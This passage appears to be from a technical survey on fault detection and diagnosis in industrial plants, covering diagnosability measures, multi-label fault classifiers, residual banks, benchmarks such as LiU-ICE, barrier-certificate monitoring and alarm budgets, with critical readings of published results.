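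The motor example considers one fault at a time, but an engineer can cover combinations by allowing several faults in the alternative explanation. Each added fault gives that explanation more ways to match the first, so the separation between them can only shrink or stay the same. Eriksson, Frisk and Krysander (2013) later applied the measure to a model of a heavy-duty diesel engine. Without a model, engineers can estimate the divergence from recorded residuals. *Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis Analysis and Open-Set Classification of Time-Series Data* (2020) does this and notes that small faults of different kinds are especially likely to give similar residuals.

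### Inputs that leave a fault hidden

The separation also depends on what the controller does. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, include the commands in their definition. Their monitor has a list of hypotheses, each with its own model of the plant, and predicts the next reading under each one. For a single sensor, their measure is

λ = min over wrong hypotheses m of (1/N) Σ E[(ŷ_true − ŷ_m)² / S_m].

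ŷ_true and ŷ_m are the readings predicted under the true hypothesis and under m, S_m is the variance of the prediction error under m, and the sum covers the last N steps. In the simple Gaussian case, λ is twice the divergence per reading. The full definition also takes the lowest value over time.

If λ is zero, the list of hypotheses is "fundamentally limited" for that sequence of commands. Kong and colleagues give the example of a plant with two actuators, the second of which works at either full or half strength. If the controller never uses the second actuator, both hypotheses always predict the same readings. Similarly, if a tank's inlet valve jams at its usual opening, the fault can't be detected until the controller tries to move the valve.

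Taking the minimum divergence matters when there are many fault sets, because a sum of divergences can be large even if one of the alternatives is indistinguishable from the true fault. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) also makes separation depend on the commands, but it measures isolation by adding up the divergences between one fault and all the others.

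Kong and colleagues prove that the probability the monitor assigns to the true fault approaches 1 as the window grows, provided that the fault is on the list, the prediction errors match the assumed noise, the filters are stable, and λ is above zero and grows without limit. The last condition is stricter than necessary in the simple case of a constant shift of one standard deviation, where λ stays at 1 but evidence still accumulates with every reading.

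The list of hypotheses may also omit the true fault, which is likely when that fault is a combination. The method therefore rejects any hypothesis whose prediction errors do not fit the noise model. If it rejects them all, it resets their probabilities to equal values. It gives a diagnosis only when the probability of one hypothesis exceeds 95%.

Kong and colleagues tested this on two simulated water tanks with three possible leaks, running 500 trials at each setting. The true fault was on the list in 80% of trials. With the full method, the failure rate fell towards zero as the window grew. Without the reset, it levelled off at up to 4%. With both the reset and the rejection step removed, it levelled off at 20%, because the monitor chose a diagnosis from the list whenever the true fault was not on it.

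The choice of commands mattered more in a second test, which simulated a Mars satellite with faults that weakened its torque about one of three axes. With the normal attitude controller, the monitor failed in more than 45% of trials, even with long windows. Choosing commands that separated the hypotheses quickly reduced the failures. Each hypothesis in these tests was a single fault, so a monitor for combinations would need a separate model for every set of faults it had to identify.

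### Distances between whole trajectories

*Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) studies actuator and sensor faults that occur together. It describes a fault set by a strength between 0 and 1 for each actuator and sensor, and compares the probability distributions of the plant's entire trajectory under different fault sets. A fault set is ε-detectable if its distribution is at least a distance ε from the healthy one, and two fault sets are ε-identifiable if their distributions are at least ε apart.

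They mainly use the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Unlike the divergence, it does not account for noise. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it equals the difference between their means, so the tank's leak gives a distance of 0.02 whether the noise is 0.02 or 0.2. An engineer therefore has to consider the noise when choosing ε.

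A larger problem for monitoring is that the definition compares the plant's true states, which the monitor may not receive. When a leak and an upward sensor drift cancel, the tank's true level falls steadily while its reading stays the same. By this definition the pair is easy to detect, even though a monitor with one level sensor would receive the same data from a healthy tank.

Ibrahim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the distance between healthy and faulty trajectories, but detectability requires a lower limit. In their example, the measured distance was 0.072 and the limit was 0.738. They present this as support for their analysis, but a fault with no effect would also satisfy the limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the same example was 44, which is better evidence that the fault set can be distinguished from healthy operation.

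One diagnostic method trains a neural network on 1,000 simulated trajectories to predict the plant's next state for given fault strengths. It then searches for the strengths that make an observed trajectory most probable. The test used a simulated spacecraft whose four reaction wheels and seven sensors could fail. The fault combinations were severe, including one that weakened three wheels and six sensors at once.

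With ten fault sets and ten noisy trajectories of each, the method chose the right set in 67% of cases, against 70% for an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates the fault strengths along with the state. Ibrahim and colleagues emphasise false alarms, which they put at 3.67% for their method and 31% for the filter. But the 3.67% follows directly from the method's 33 wrong choices among ten equally common sets, which give an average false-alarm rate of 33/900. The same calculation gives about 3.3% for the filter, so its 31% must have been calculated differently. The test shows that either method can often recognise a severe combination from a short list, but not that the new method is better.

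### One label or one answer per fault

A classifier learns to diagnose faults from labelled examples. The usual design gives each case one label, such as "leak" or "drift". To cover combinations, it needs a label for every possible set of faults, so ten faults require 1,024 labels and examples of each. Multi-label classification instead uses a separate yes-or-no output for each fault, so ten faults need only ten outputs. It can report several faults at once, including combinations missing from the training data.

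Many studies still assign only one label to each sample. *Multimodal Defect Recognition for Electrical Transformers Based on Improved Dempster–Shafer Evidence Fusion* treats its ten equipment states as mutually exclusive and acknowledges that its method cannot identify concurrent faults.

A classifier may confuse a combination of faults with a single fault even when the combination has its own label. *Attention-Fused Staged DWT-LSTM for Fault Diagnosis of Embedded Sensors in Asphalt Pavement* compares several classifiers on sensors that may drift, with or without a second fault. A support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary between their examples, labelled 55 samples of pure drift as compound faults. A nearest-neighbour method labelled 120 samples of compound faults as pure drift. A network that first learned the single faults and then combined what it had learned was more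 than 97% accurate on each of the three compound types.

A classifier with a separate output for each fault can still give the wrong answer for a new combination. In the tank with two level sensors, a leak alone gives the test pattern 110, a drift in the first sensor 101 and a drift in the second 011. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognise leaks using only data from healthy runs and single faults. It could learn that there is a leak when the first two tests trigger, or when the first test triggers and the third does not. Both rules fit the training data perfectly.

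When a leak and a drift together give 111, the first rule detects the leak and the second misses it. But the first rule also reports a leak when both sensors drift and the tank isn't leaking. Nothing in the training data favours either rule, so the outcome depends on which one the learning program happens to find.

### How to score a fault set

*Long-Tailed Multi-Label Diagnosis of Compound Faults in Wind Turbine Gearboxes* sets out the usual scores:

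- Exact match is the share of cases in which every answer is right.
- Hamming loss is the share of all yes-or-no answers that are wrong.
- F1 combines precision, the share of reported faults that are real, with recall, the share of real faults that the classifier reports. Macro-F1 is its average over the fault types.

A classifier can be accurate on each fault and still often get the whole fault set wrong. If it has 20 outputs that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, it gets the whole set right in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of cases. To get 95% of fault sets right, each output would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

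Errors are rarely independent. With the same 95% accuracy per output, exact match could be as high as 95% if all the errors fell in the same cases, or zero if every case had exactly one error. Accuracy per output therefore does not determine how often a maintenance crew would receive the right list. The PAC guarantee for perception systems has the same limitation, since it bounds the average number of errors per case.

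Exact match can also mislead if most cases are healthy. Suppose each of 20 independent faults is present in 1% of cases. A classifier that never reports a fault has an exact match of 82%. One that gets every healthy case and single fault right but every combination wrong has an exact match of 98.3%. A useful test therefore reports results for combinations separately, and distinguishes combinations that appeared in training from those that did not.

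### An early test on a chemical plant

In *Simultaneous fault diagnosis in chemical plants using Support Vector Machines*, Yélamos, Escudero and colleagues (2007) ran an early test of this approach on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. They trained a classifier on 351 samples of each of 20 single faults, then tested it on up to four faults at once without training it on any combination.

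The classifier could not recognise nine of the 20 faults even when each occurred alone. Yélamos and colleagues built their combinations from six faults that it recognised well. These are its F1 scores, in percent.

| Faults present | F1 for each fault, in the same order |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 98.7, 97.8 |
| 6 and 7 | 98.8, 99.9 |
| 17 and 18 | 95.4, 79.1 |
| 2, 7 and 17 | 94.9, 99.5, 95.5 |
| 2, 7, 17 and 18 | 94.5, 71.3, 93.5, 14.6 |

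The scores for two and three faults are impressive for an untuned classifier. When all four faults were present, the classifier reported fault 18 in only 79 of 1,003 samples, so it got the full set right in at most 8% of them. It also wrongly reported fault 12 in 415 samples. The table omits these false reports because it lists only the faults that were present.

The F1 scores are also easier to achieve than they look. Fault 2 was present in 96% of the four-fault test samples, so a detector that always reported it would have scored 97.9 for that fault, higher than the classifier's 94.5. Yélamos and colleagues showed that a classifier can recognise some combinations after learning only the individual faults, but not that it can reliably identify the full set of faults present.

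### Recent tests on combinations

Tests in 2025 and 2026 used more powerful classifiers. In *Compound Fault Diagnosis for Train Transmission Systems Using Deep Learning* (2025), Rico, Raghavan and Jayavelu studied a train's motor, gearbox and two axle boxes on a test rig. They trained 17 neural networks, one for each fault, on the frequency content of vibration and current signals. Accuracy was 97.67% on a test set without fault combinations and 93.93% on the final set of 252 samples, which included combinations.

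Rico and colleagues describe the final set as having 42 compound faults, but only 25 of these are combinations. The others are the healthy condition and 16 single faults. Five of the combinations were in the training data and 20 were new. The published counts imply six samples of each condition, so 120 of the 252 samples were new combinations. Rico and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the new combinations.

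If the networks were as accurate on the healthy and single-fault samples as in the earlier test, they got roughly 91.4% of their answers right on the seen and new combinations together. Always answering "no fault" would have got 86.8% right on the same samples. Across the whole final set, the published accuracy means an average of about one wrong answer per sample, so many of the predicted fault sets may have been wrong. Six samples are also too few to judge any one combination, since even six correct results would be compatible with a true accuracy of only 61%.

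Rico and colleagues argue that frequency data suits compound faults because the Fourier transform of two added signals is the sum of their transforms. This is true of the full transform, but the networks received only amplitudes, which do not simply add because two vibrations at the same frequency can partly cancel, as the leak and the drift do.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of training on combinations more clearly. The study used vibration recordings from 33 bearings. Five were healthy, and the rest had damage to the inner ring, the outer ring, a ball, or a combination of two of these. Vieira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the bearings, with no bearing in both the training and test data. Otherwise, a classifier can learn to recognise individual bearings. In earlier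 studies that the paper cites, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when different bearings were used for training and testing.

The measure is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a bearing with a given fault than to one without it, averaged over the three faults. Guessing gives 50%. The best classifier reached 80.5% when the training data included combinations of faults and 74.8% when it did not. A comparable classifier that assigned one label per case could not identify any combination when trained without them, because it had no labels for combinations.

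Missing combinations may not explain the whole fall. Removing them also cut the number of training bearings from 14 to eight, and Vieira and colleagues found that fewer bearings made the classifier worse in general. A fairer comparison would have replaced each two-fault bearing with a single-fault one.

*Open circuit fault localization in dual active bridge based simultaneous battery charging* tested a classifier on failures of three electronic switches after training it on failures of one or two. The test included all 220 possible triples of the 12 switches, along with the single failures, the pairs and a healthy condition. The overall F1 score was 0.846. This is encouraging for combinations with one more failure than those in training, but the training data already contained examples of how pairs of failures interact.

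The highest recent score comes from an easier test. In *When Industrial Faults Overlap*, Modar, Ganmati and El Farissi (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise patterns such as trends, sudden shifts and cycles in control charts, which plot a process measurement over time. Their synthetic data covered normal behaviour, six single patterns and five selected combinations, in windows of 32 observations. The network got every label right in 96.11% of windows, and 1.04% of individual labels were wrong.

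With seven outputs, these two figures mean that a misclassified window had almost two wrong outputs on average, as happens when the network reports one pattern in place of another. Short shifts were the hardest to recognise, because a shift late in the window leaves few observations after it. The training and test data appear to come from the same 12 scenarios, so the score is weak evidence of how well the network would recognise new combinations. Modar and colleagues leave wider mixtures, changing noise and real plants to later work.

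The bearing and charger tests give fairly good evidence that models with separate outputs can recognise some combinations missing from training. The bearing result also suggests that leaving combinations out of training lowers accuracy. Plant engineers should be most cautious about faults that affect the same measurements, because single-fault examples do not show whether their effects add or cancel.

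### Language models above diagnostic tools

A plant that already has a specialised classifier may add a language model above it to combine the classifier's diagnosis with other evidence. This should help if each is right in cases where the other is wrong. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested how much of this possible improvement seven language models could achieve.

The main test in this October 2026 study used 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, divided equally among normal operation and five single faults. Each model first diagnosed a run from a numerical summary alone. It then received the same prompt again, to measure how often its answer changed without new information. The final prompt added a specialist classifier's diagnosis. The table shows average results over the seven models. A missed correction means the specialist was right but the model stayed wrong. An abandoned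 answer means the model was right at first but the specialist's error misled it.

| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy | Missed corrections | Abandoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.7% | – | – |
| Model with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, also with the model's own first diagnosis | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
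| Specialist alone | 83.3% | – | – |
| Perfect choice between model and specialist | 92.8% | – | – |

Choosing perfectly between the two sources would have beaten the specialist by 9.4 percentage points, but the models finished 5.9 points below it. In the 394 cases where exactly one source was right, the models gave 239 correct answers, while copying the specialist every time would have given 295.

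The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist by itself but used none of the 15 corrections available to it. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections but gave up nine of the 12 right answers it should have kept. Telling the models to weigh both sources made them less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong.

Kim tested higher reasoning effort on four models. It raised their unaided accuracy by 5.2 points, but their accuracy with the specialist rose by only about 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Using a different specialist gave almost the same shortfall. In 22 comparisons on two sets of bearing data, only one showed a clear gain over the better source, three showed a clear loss, and the other 18 were inconclusive.

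Two features of the design affect how far these figures apply elsewhere. The prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as a prior rather than physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. Kim also chose a specialist that made enough errors for a model to correct, so the potential gain of 9.4 points may be unusually large. The combined system should still be compared with the specialist alone, since a comparison with the unaided model would have shown a gain of 12.8 points.

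Every run had at most one fault, so the models only had to choose between two answers. If the plant had both a leak and a drifting sensor, the specialist might report only the leak and the language model only the drift. Choosing either answer would leave a fault in the plant. The system would have to merge the two diagnoses, while still rejecting a second fault that one model had reported by mistake.

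## Monitors that raise alarms

A monitor that only raises alarms is the least intrusive kind to add to a working plant. It never changes a command, so its mistakes waste operators' time but cannot upset the process. It prevents harm only if someone responds. These monitors differ in what they require from engineers beforehand and in what they report when two faults occur together.

### Banks of residuals

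A residual bank is a set of residuals, each designed to be sensitive to some faults and not others. To make a residual insensitive to a fault, engineers treat the fault as an unknown disturbance and set up the calculation so that the disturbance does not affect the result. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) points out that if the fault affects only one sensor, they have to leave that sensor out of the residual.

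The most useful arrangement is for each residual to respond to only one fault, so that a monitor can read off any combination of faults directly. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) calls this property strong isolability. *Disturbance decoupled functional observers for fault estimation in nonlinear systems* (2023) designs a bank of such residuals for a chemical reactor in which the coolant may enter at the wrong temperature and the concentration sensor may be faulty.

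A less demanding arrangement makes each residual insensitive to only one fault. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes a bank of this kind for three actuators. A single fault triggers two residuals, and the untriggered one identifies the faulty actuator. Any two faults trigger all three residuals, so the monitor cannot identify the pair. The method also cannot handle an actuator fault and a sensor fault at the same time. *Fault-Tolerant Control Allocation* (2013) describes an intermediate design, in which a bank whose residuals have k independent components can isolate up to k − 1 simultaneous actuator faults.

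The leaking tank shows why strong isolability often cannot be achieved. A residual that responds only to the leak must be unaffected by drift in every level sensor, so it cannot use any of them. Adding level sensors does not help if the new ones can also drift. The engineer has to assume either that at least one sensor is reliable or that only a limited number can fail together.

### Choosing residuals and sensors

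For a large plant, structural analysis finds possible residuals from a list of which variables appear in which equations. It doesn't need the values of the plant's parameters, so engineers can use it before the plant is built. A standard procedure, the Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition, picks out the part of the model that has more equations than unknowns. Within that part, the smallest sets with one more equation than unknowns are called minimally structurally overdetermined (MSO) sets. Each MSO set gives a residual, which engineers compute by solving all but one of the equations for the unknowns and checking whether the remaining equation holds.

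*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three tanks in a row. Liquid flows from each tank through a valve, and any tank or valve may be faulty. Sensors measure the inflow, the pressure in the first tank and the flow through the second valve. The model has 12 equations and 10 unknowns.

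One residual starts from the inflow and the first tank's pressure, which together give the flow through the first valve. That flow gives the second tank's pressure, and the second tank's balance equation then predicts how fast this pressure should change. The residual uses equations for the first two tanks and the first valve, so it responds to faults there but not to faults further downstream.

The same equations show where a new sensor would help. Every residual that uses the second valve's equation must also use the equations for the third tank and third valve, because no sensor measures the pressure between them. Faults in these three components therefore trigger the same residuals. A pressure sensor on the third tank would distinguish faults in the second valve from faults in the other two components, and a flow meter at the outlet would then distinguish faults in those two from each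 other.

Distinguishing combinations of faults takes even more sensors. In *Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (2020), one fault can be told from another if its equation is still in the overdetermined part of the model after the other fault's equation is deleted. To compare a fault with a pair of faults, an engineer can delete both of the pair's equations. The three-tank model has only two spare equations, so deleting those of the first and second tanks leaves no residual, and faults in those two tanks could explain any readings. The bank can isolate some single faults, but only on the assumption that no such pair is present.

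More sensors do not always improve fault isolation. For the hydraulics that turn a wind turbine's blades, *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) finds that the best structural result requires measuring the position of each of the three cylinders and the pressure in one of its two chambers. Measuring the pressure in the other chambers as well would not separate any more faults. These results are best cases because structural analysis ignores noise and fault size.

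### Neural residuals with uncertainty estimates

Structural analysis identifies which variables a residual should use, but calculating the residual also requires the functions that relate those variables. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the unknown functions with neural networks trained only on fault-free data. Engineers therefore need the structure of the equations and records of normal operation, but no examples of faults.

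A false alarm does particular damage in consistency-based diagnosis. Each alarm rules out explanations, so a false one can rule out the correct explanation. Mohammadi and colleagues try to prevent false alarms by training several networks for each residual. Each network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the next reading. If μ is the average of the means, the total variance is

σ² = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ)².

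The first term estimates the noise in the plant. The second measures how much the networks disagree, which usually increases when conditions differ from those in training. If the disagreement is too large, the monitor reports only "out of range". Otherwise it raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 2.576σ, a threshold that normally distributed noise exceeds 1% of the time.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed threshold on a simulated two-tank system, the urea-dosing system of a heavy truck, and a car engine. The truck and engine data came from real equipment. The table gives the percentage of healthy samples that triggered a false alarm and the percentage of faulty samples that triggered no alarm.

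| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, new rule | Missed, fixed threshold | Missed, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 4.3 | 1.2 | 14.2 | 16.8 |
| Truck | 15.0 | 3.7 | 36.5 | 50.9 |
| Engine | 2.5 | 0.5 | 34.6 | 38.4 |

On all three systems, false alarms fell by more than two-thirds, but missed faults rose. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from a drop in a combined error score that overall diagnosis improved. This score counts isolation errors only when the monitor detects a fault, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would score zero, the best possible result. The evidence supports a trade of fewer false alarms for more missed faults, which may not suit every plant.

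The "out of range" verdict is likely to be a weakness when several faults occur at once. A fault can push the plant into unfamiliar conditions, and two faults together may push it further. The monitor would then give no conclusion when operators most need one. The published results cover only single faults, so they do not show how often this happens.

A network may also learn a correlation instead of the physical relationship. In the two-tank test, one residual kept responding to a blockage that should not have affected it, which undermines the fault signature that the diagnosis relies on. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest also training the network on data from faults elsewhere in the plant, as examples of normal behaviour for the part it covers.

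### The LiU-ICE engine benchmark

The engine in that study comes from LiU-ICE, a public benchmark from Linköping University in Sweden. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compares six teams' monitors on this benchmark. The data contain eight sensor signals and two actuator signals from a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench. The teams also received a model with 94 equations but no parameter values.

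The four possible faults were a leak in the intake manifold and errors in three sensors. The training data contained one fault-free drive and seven faulty ones, each about 30 minutes long. The test data also included fault sizes missing from the data the teams received. The table shows average results. Isolation was measured only where a monitor had correctly detected a fault.

| Team | False alarms | Faults detected | Correct fault ranked first |
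|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

Team 4 was best at detecting faults, and Team 2 was best at isolating them. When Team 4's monitor did not identify the fault, it usually reported an unknown fault, which is less misleading than naming the wrong component. Jung and colleagues think changes in air pressure and temperature between drives probably caused many of the false alarms. Team 2 avoided them by fitting small local models and using their estimated parameters to classify faults. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) similarly estimates how much each actuator's effect on the plant has changed.

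In Team 5's own tests, which split the available samples into training and test sets, the monitor had correctly identified between 80% and 99.6% of faults, depending on the type. On the benchmark's new drives, it identified 37.2%. Sharing drives between the training and test data makes a test too easy, as sharing bearings did in the vibration tests.

Each LiU-ICE recording has at most one fault, so the benchmark does not test combinations of faults. It provides good evidence of how monitors perform under new fault sizes and weather.

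### Subsystem detectors joined to a causal graph

Many plants have no usable equations, but their engineers can draw a diagram of what affects what. *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (Steude, Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that requires such a diagram, records of normal operation, and a list of which signals belong to which subsystem. The diagram is a causal graph whose arrows show where a fault in each subsystem can spread.

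A neural network learns to reproduce normal data. When it reproduces a subsystem's signals badly, the monitor marks that subsystem as symptomatic. The symptoms may have spread from elsewhere, so an algorithm then searches the graph for their source:

1. List every subsystem from which the arrows lead to a symptom. A symptomatic subsystem counts as leading to itself.
2. Score each candidate between 0 and 1 on four criteria: the share of unexplained symptoms it can reach, how closely symptoms cluster around it, whether it is symptomatic itself, and the length of the longest chain of symptomatic subsystems starting from it. Add the scores using chosen weights.
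3. Accept the candidate with the highest total, and any other whose total is at least a fraction θ of it.
4. Remove the symptoms that the accepted candidates explain, and repeat until none remain.

This is a shortcut that avoids an exhaustive search for hitting sets. The algorithm can find several causes by repeating the steps. In an illustrated example whose graph had two separate clusters of symptoms and no loops, it correctly returned two sources.

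Loops in the graph make combinations of faults much harder to identify. If every subsystem can affect every other, any candidate reaches all the symptoms, so the search always stops after one round. Feedback control creates such loops. In the tank, the level affects the sensor, the sensor affects the controller, the controller moves the valve, and the valve changes the level. A leak and a drifting sensor might both cause symptoms, yet either alone could explain them all. An engineer can lower θ to include more candidates. In an example with several clusters and a graph containing loops, the algorithm returned one source at θ = 1, added a second at 0.9 and a third at 0.8. However, a longer list of candidates doesn't establish that more than one is faulty.

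Steude and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials on graphs with 5 to 100 subsystems. Each trial had one true source, so none tested combinations of faults. The monitor included the true source in its answer in 82 trials, and in 73 of those it also narrowed the list of symptomatic subsystems. It returned the true source alone in 30. In ten of the other 18 trials, the detector never marked the faulty subsystem as symptomatic, and in the remaining eight the graph search rejected it.

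The Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working water plant with six stages and 51 signals, provides a limited test. Its public dataset records deliberate attacks on sensors and actuators, and Steude and colleagues used 11 of them. The monitor named at least one attacked stage in eight of these cases, while always naming the first stage would have succeeded in six.

Four of the attacks affected two stages. The monitor identified one of the two stages in three of these attacks and neither in the fourth. Each time, the detector had failed to mark at least one of the attacked stages, so the graph search started from incomplete symptoms. Steude and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully check the causal graph. The approach can help a maintenance crew decide where to start looking, but this evidence does not support using it to identify all the faults present.

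### A statistical test for learned barrier certificates

Residuals and subsystem detectors are used to detect departures from normal behaviour. An alternative is to monitor whether the argument for the plant's safety still holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) does this for systems with random disturbances. The barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the value of B at the starting state.

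When B is a neural network trained on data, it may not meet the last condition everywhere, and a fault can break the condition later. The monitor therefore tests whether B tends to rise. It starts with an evidence score M of 1 and updates it at each step:

new M = M × (1 + λ × change in B).

The weight λ works like the size of a bet that B will rise. The monitor sets λ from earlier readings and caps it at 1/B, which keeps M from becoming negative. If λ is 5, M grows by 10% when B rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and shrinks by 10% when B falls by the same amount.

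As long as the certificate is valid, M does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of M *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. Operators can check M after every step and stop whenever they like without weakening this guarantee. By contrast, an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate has a more than 99% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 100 independent repetitions.

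The guarantee covers one episode, such as a batch or a robot's attempt at a task, because M resets to 1 at the start of each. Engineers could keep the total false-alarm probability for 1,000 episodes at 5% by dividing it equally among them, but this would raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000.

There is no matching guarantee of detection. Because of the limit on λ, M cannot grow faster than B during a steady rise, so at α = 5%, B must increase at least twentyfold before an alarm. If B starts at 0.02, it must reach at least 0.4, and the system may leave the safe region before the alarm is raised.

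Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on abstract equations and a simulated robot arm, but not on an industrial plant. With valid certificates and the standard threshold, false alarms occurred in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state, below the 5% limit. The next table gives results for the robot arm and for two oscillating systems with invalid certificates.

| Test system | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the safe region |
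|---|---|---|
| Oscillator with an added disturbance | 47.3% | 0% |
| Oscillator with a neural controller | 46.7% | 42.9% |
| Robot arm with injected faults | 76.1% | 46.1% |

An alarm does not always mean danger. In the disturbed oscillator, the monitor raised an alarm when the certificate was no longer valid, but no run became unsafe. In the oscillator with a neural controller, the monitor raised an alarm before only about half of the exits from the safe region.

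A model controlled the robot by turning camera images and written instructions into movements. The faults included rotated commands and a constant force pushing the hand. The monitor warned of 64 of the 83 exits before they happened, half of them at least 2.6 seconds ahead. Most of the exits without a warning happened within two seconds of the start. Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to get faster warnings, which raised the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 27%. The monitor raised no alarms in the 30 fault-free runs.

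One robot test combined rotated commands with an actuator that ignored small movements. The monitor raised an alarm in 24 of 30 runs, the same number as for the rotation alone. It detects combined faults if their joint effect makes B rise, but it cannot isolate them. It also cannot determine whether the equipment or the controller is responsible, because both affect B.

A plant's monitor would also have to rely on sensor readings, whereas the robot's monitor received 134 exact values from the simulator, including the positions of the joints and objects. If a drifting level sensor hides an overfill in a tank, B stays steady and the test finds no evidence against the certificate, even though the certificate no longer protects the tank.

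### Several local monitors

So far each monitor has had access to every signal it needs. In a large plant, it may be simpler to place a monitor at each unit, where it receives only local signals. Zhang (2020), in *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction*, gives the corresponding form of diagnosability. A fault f is co-diagnosable if there is a number k such that, for every run s that ends in f and every continuation t,

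|t| ≥ k ⇒ for some monitor i, every run u with Pᵢ(u) = Pᵢ(st) contains f.

Here Pᵢ keeps only the events that monitor i receives. At least one monitor must become certain within the same bounded delay, but it can be a different monitor in different runs.

Local monitors can miss a fault because they don't compare signals from different places. For example, if a healthy pipe has a flow meter at each end, both meters log "high" or both log "low", depending on demand. When a leak opens during high demand, the inlet meter logs "high" and the outlet meter logs "low". A central monitor can detect the contradiction immediately. A monitor at either end receives only a log that also occurs in a healthy pipe, so the leak is diagnosable but not co-diagnosable.

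An engineer can check co-diagnosability by extending the twin-plant test to give each monitor its own fault-free copy of the plant, which must match the events that monitor receives. If the faulty copy can keep running in a cycle after the fault while every fault-free copy still matches, all the monitors can miss the fault. A plant with 50 states gives at most 2,500 combinations to search for one monitor, but about 312 million for four. Zhang shows that the general problem needs only polynomial memory, though the time may grow exponentially with the number of monitors.

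Local monitors still work well for faults that leave evidence nearby, and they do not all depend on one network or computer. Together they can also diagnose a combination of faults if each fault is co-diagnosable in a model that includes the combined runs. One monitor may identify a leak while another identifies a worn pump, and engineers can combine their reports as they would those of separate diagnosers.

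Co-diagnosability requires only one monitor to be able to diagnose each fault, so it does not guarantee a backup. If a second fault disables the only monitor that can diagnose the first, the first may go undetected. The engineer therefore needs to include monitor failures in the model or require at least two monitors to be able to diagnose each fault.

### The alarm budget

Real monitors also raise false alarms. If each of 50 monitors raises one per 1,000 hours, the plant gets a false alarm every 20 hours, or about 438 a year. If the plant also has ten real faults a year and the monitors detect all of them, about 98% of the alarms are false, and operators may soon stop treating alarms as urgent.

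To reduce the total for 50 monitors to one false alarm per 1,000 hours, each monitor may average only one per 50,000 hours. Verifying that rate for one monitor with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 hours (17 years) of testing, even if no false alarms occurred.

Published error rates often look better than they would in a control room because they are given per sample rather than per hour. The neural residuals for the engine gave false alarms on 0.5% of healthy samples, which at 20 samples a second is 360 an hour. Many of these false alarms probably belong to the same few episodes, so an engineer needs to know how they cluster before estimating how often they would interrupt an operator.

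Requiring two monitors to agree sharply reduces false alerts. Suppose the 50 monitors form 25 pairs, and the system alerts the operator only if both monitors in a pair raise an alarm within an hour of each other. If their false alarms are independent, the operator gets a false alert about once every 20,000 hours. But monitors often share causes of error, such as the changes in air pressure and temperature in the engine tests. If one in ten of each monitor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off its partner, the interval falls to about 400 hours.

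Requiring monitors to agree before raising an alarm also reduces detection. If two monitors each independently detect 90% of faults, both detect only 81%. The loss is much worse when one fault disables a monitor that should detect another. In the tank with two level sensors, a drift in the first sensor can cancel the effect of a leak on that sensor's residual, so only the second sensor's residual responds. A rule that requires both residuals to respond would suppress the only correct alarm for as long as the two faults cancel.

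With a third level sensor, the plant can require two of the three residuals to indicate a fault before it alerts the operator. The leak then still triggers an alert if drift in one sensor hides it, and a single false alarm does not trigger one. This rule tolerates one drifting sensor but fails if two drift in the same way. Without a third sensor, a single alarm can go to the maintenance crew as a request for inspection, while alarms from both monitors alert the operator immediately. In either arrangement, a monitor that is disconnected or reports "out of range" should not count as a vote that the plant is healthy.

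## Monitors that test, block or take over

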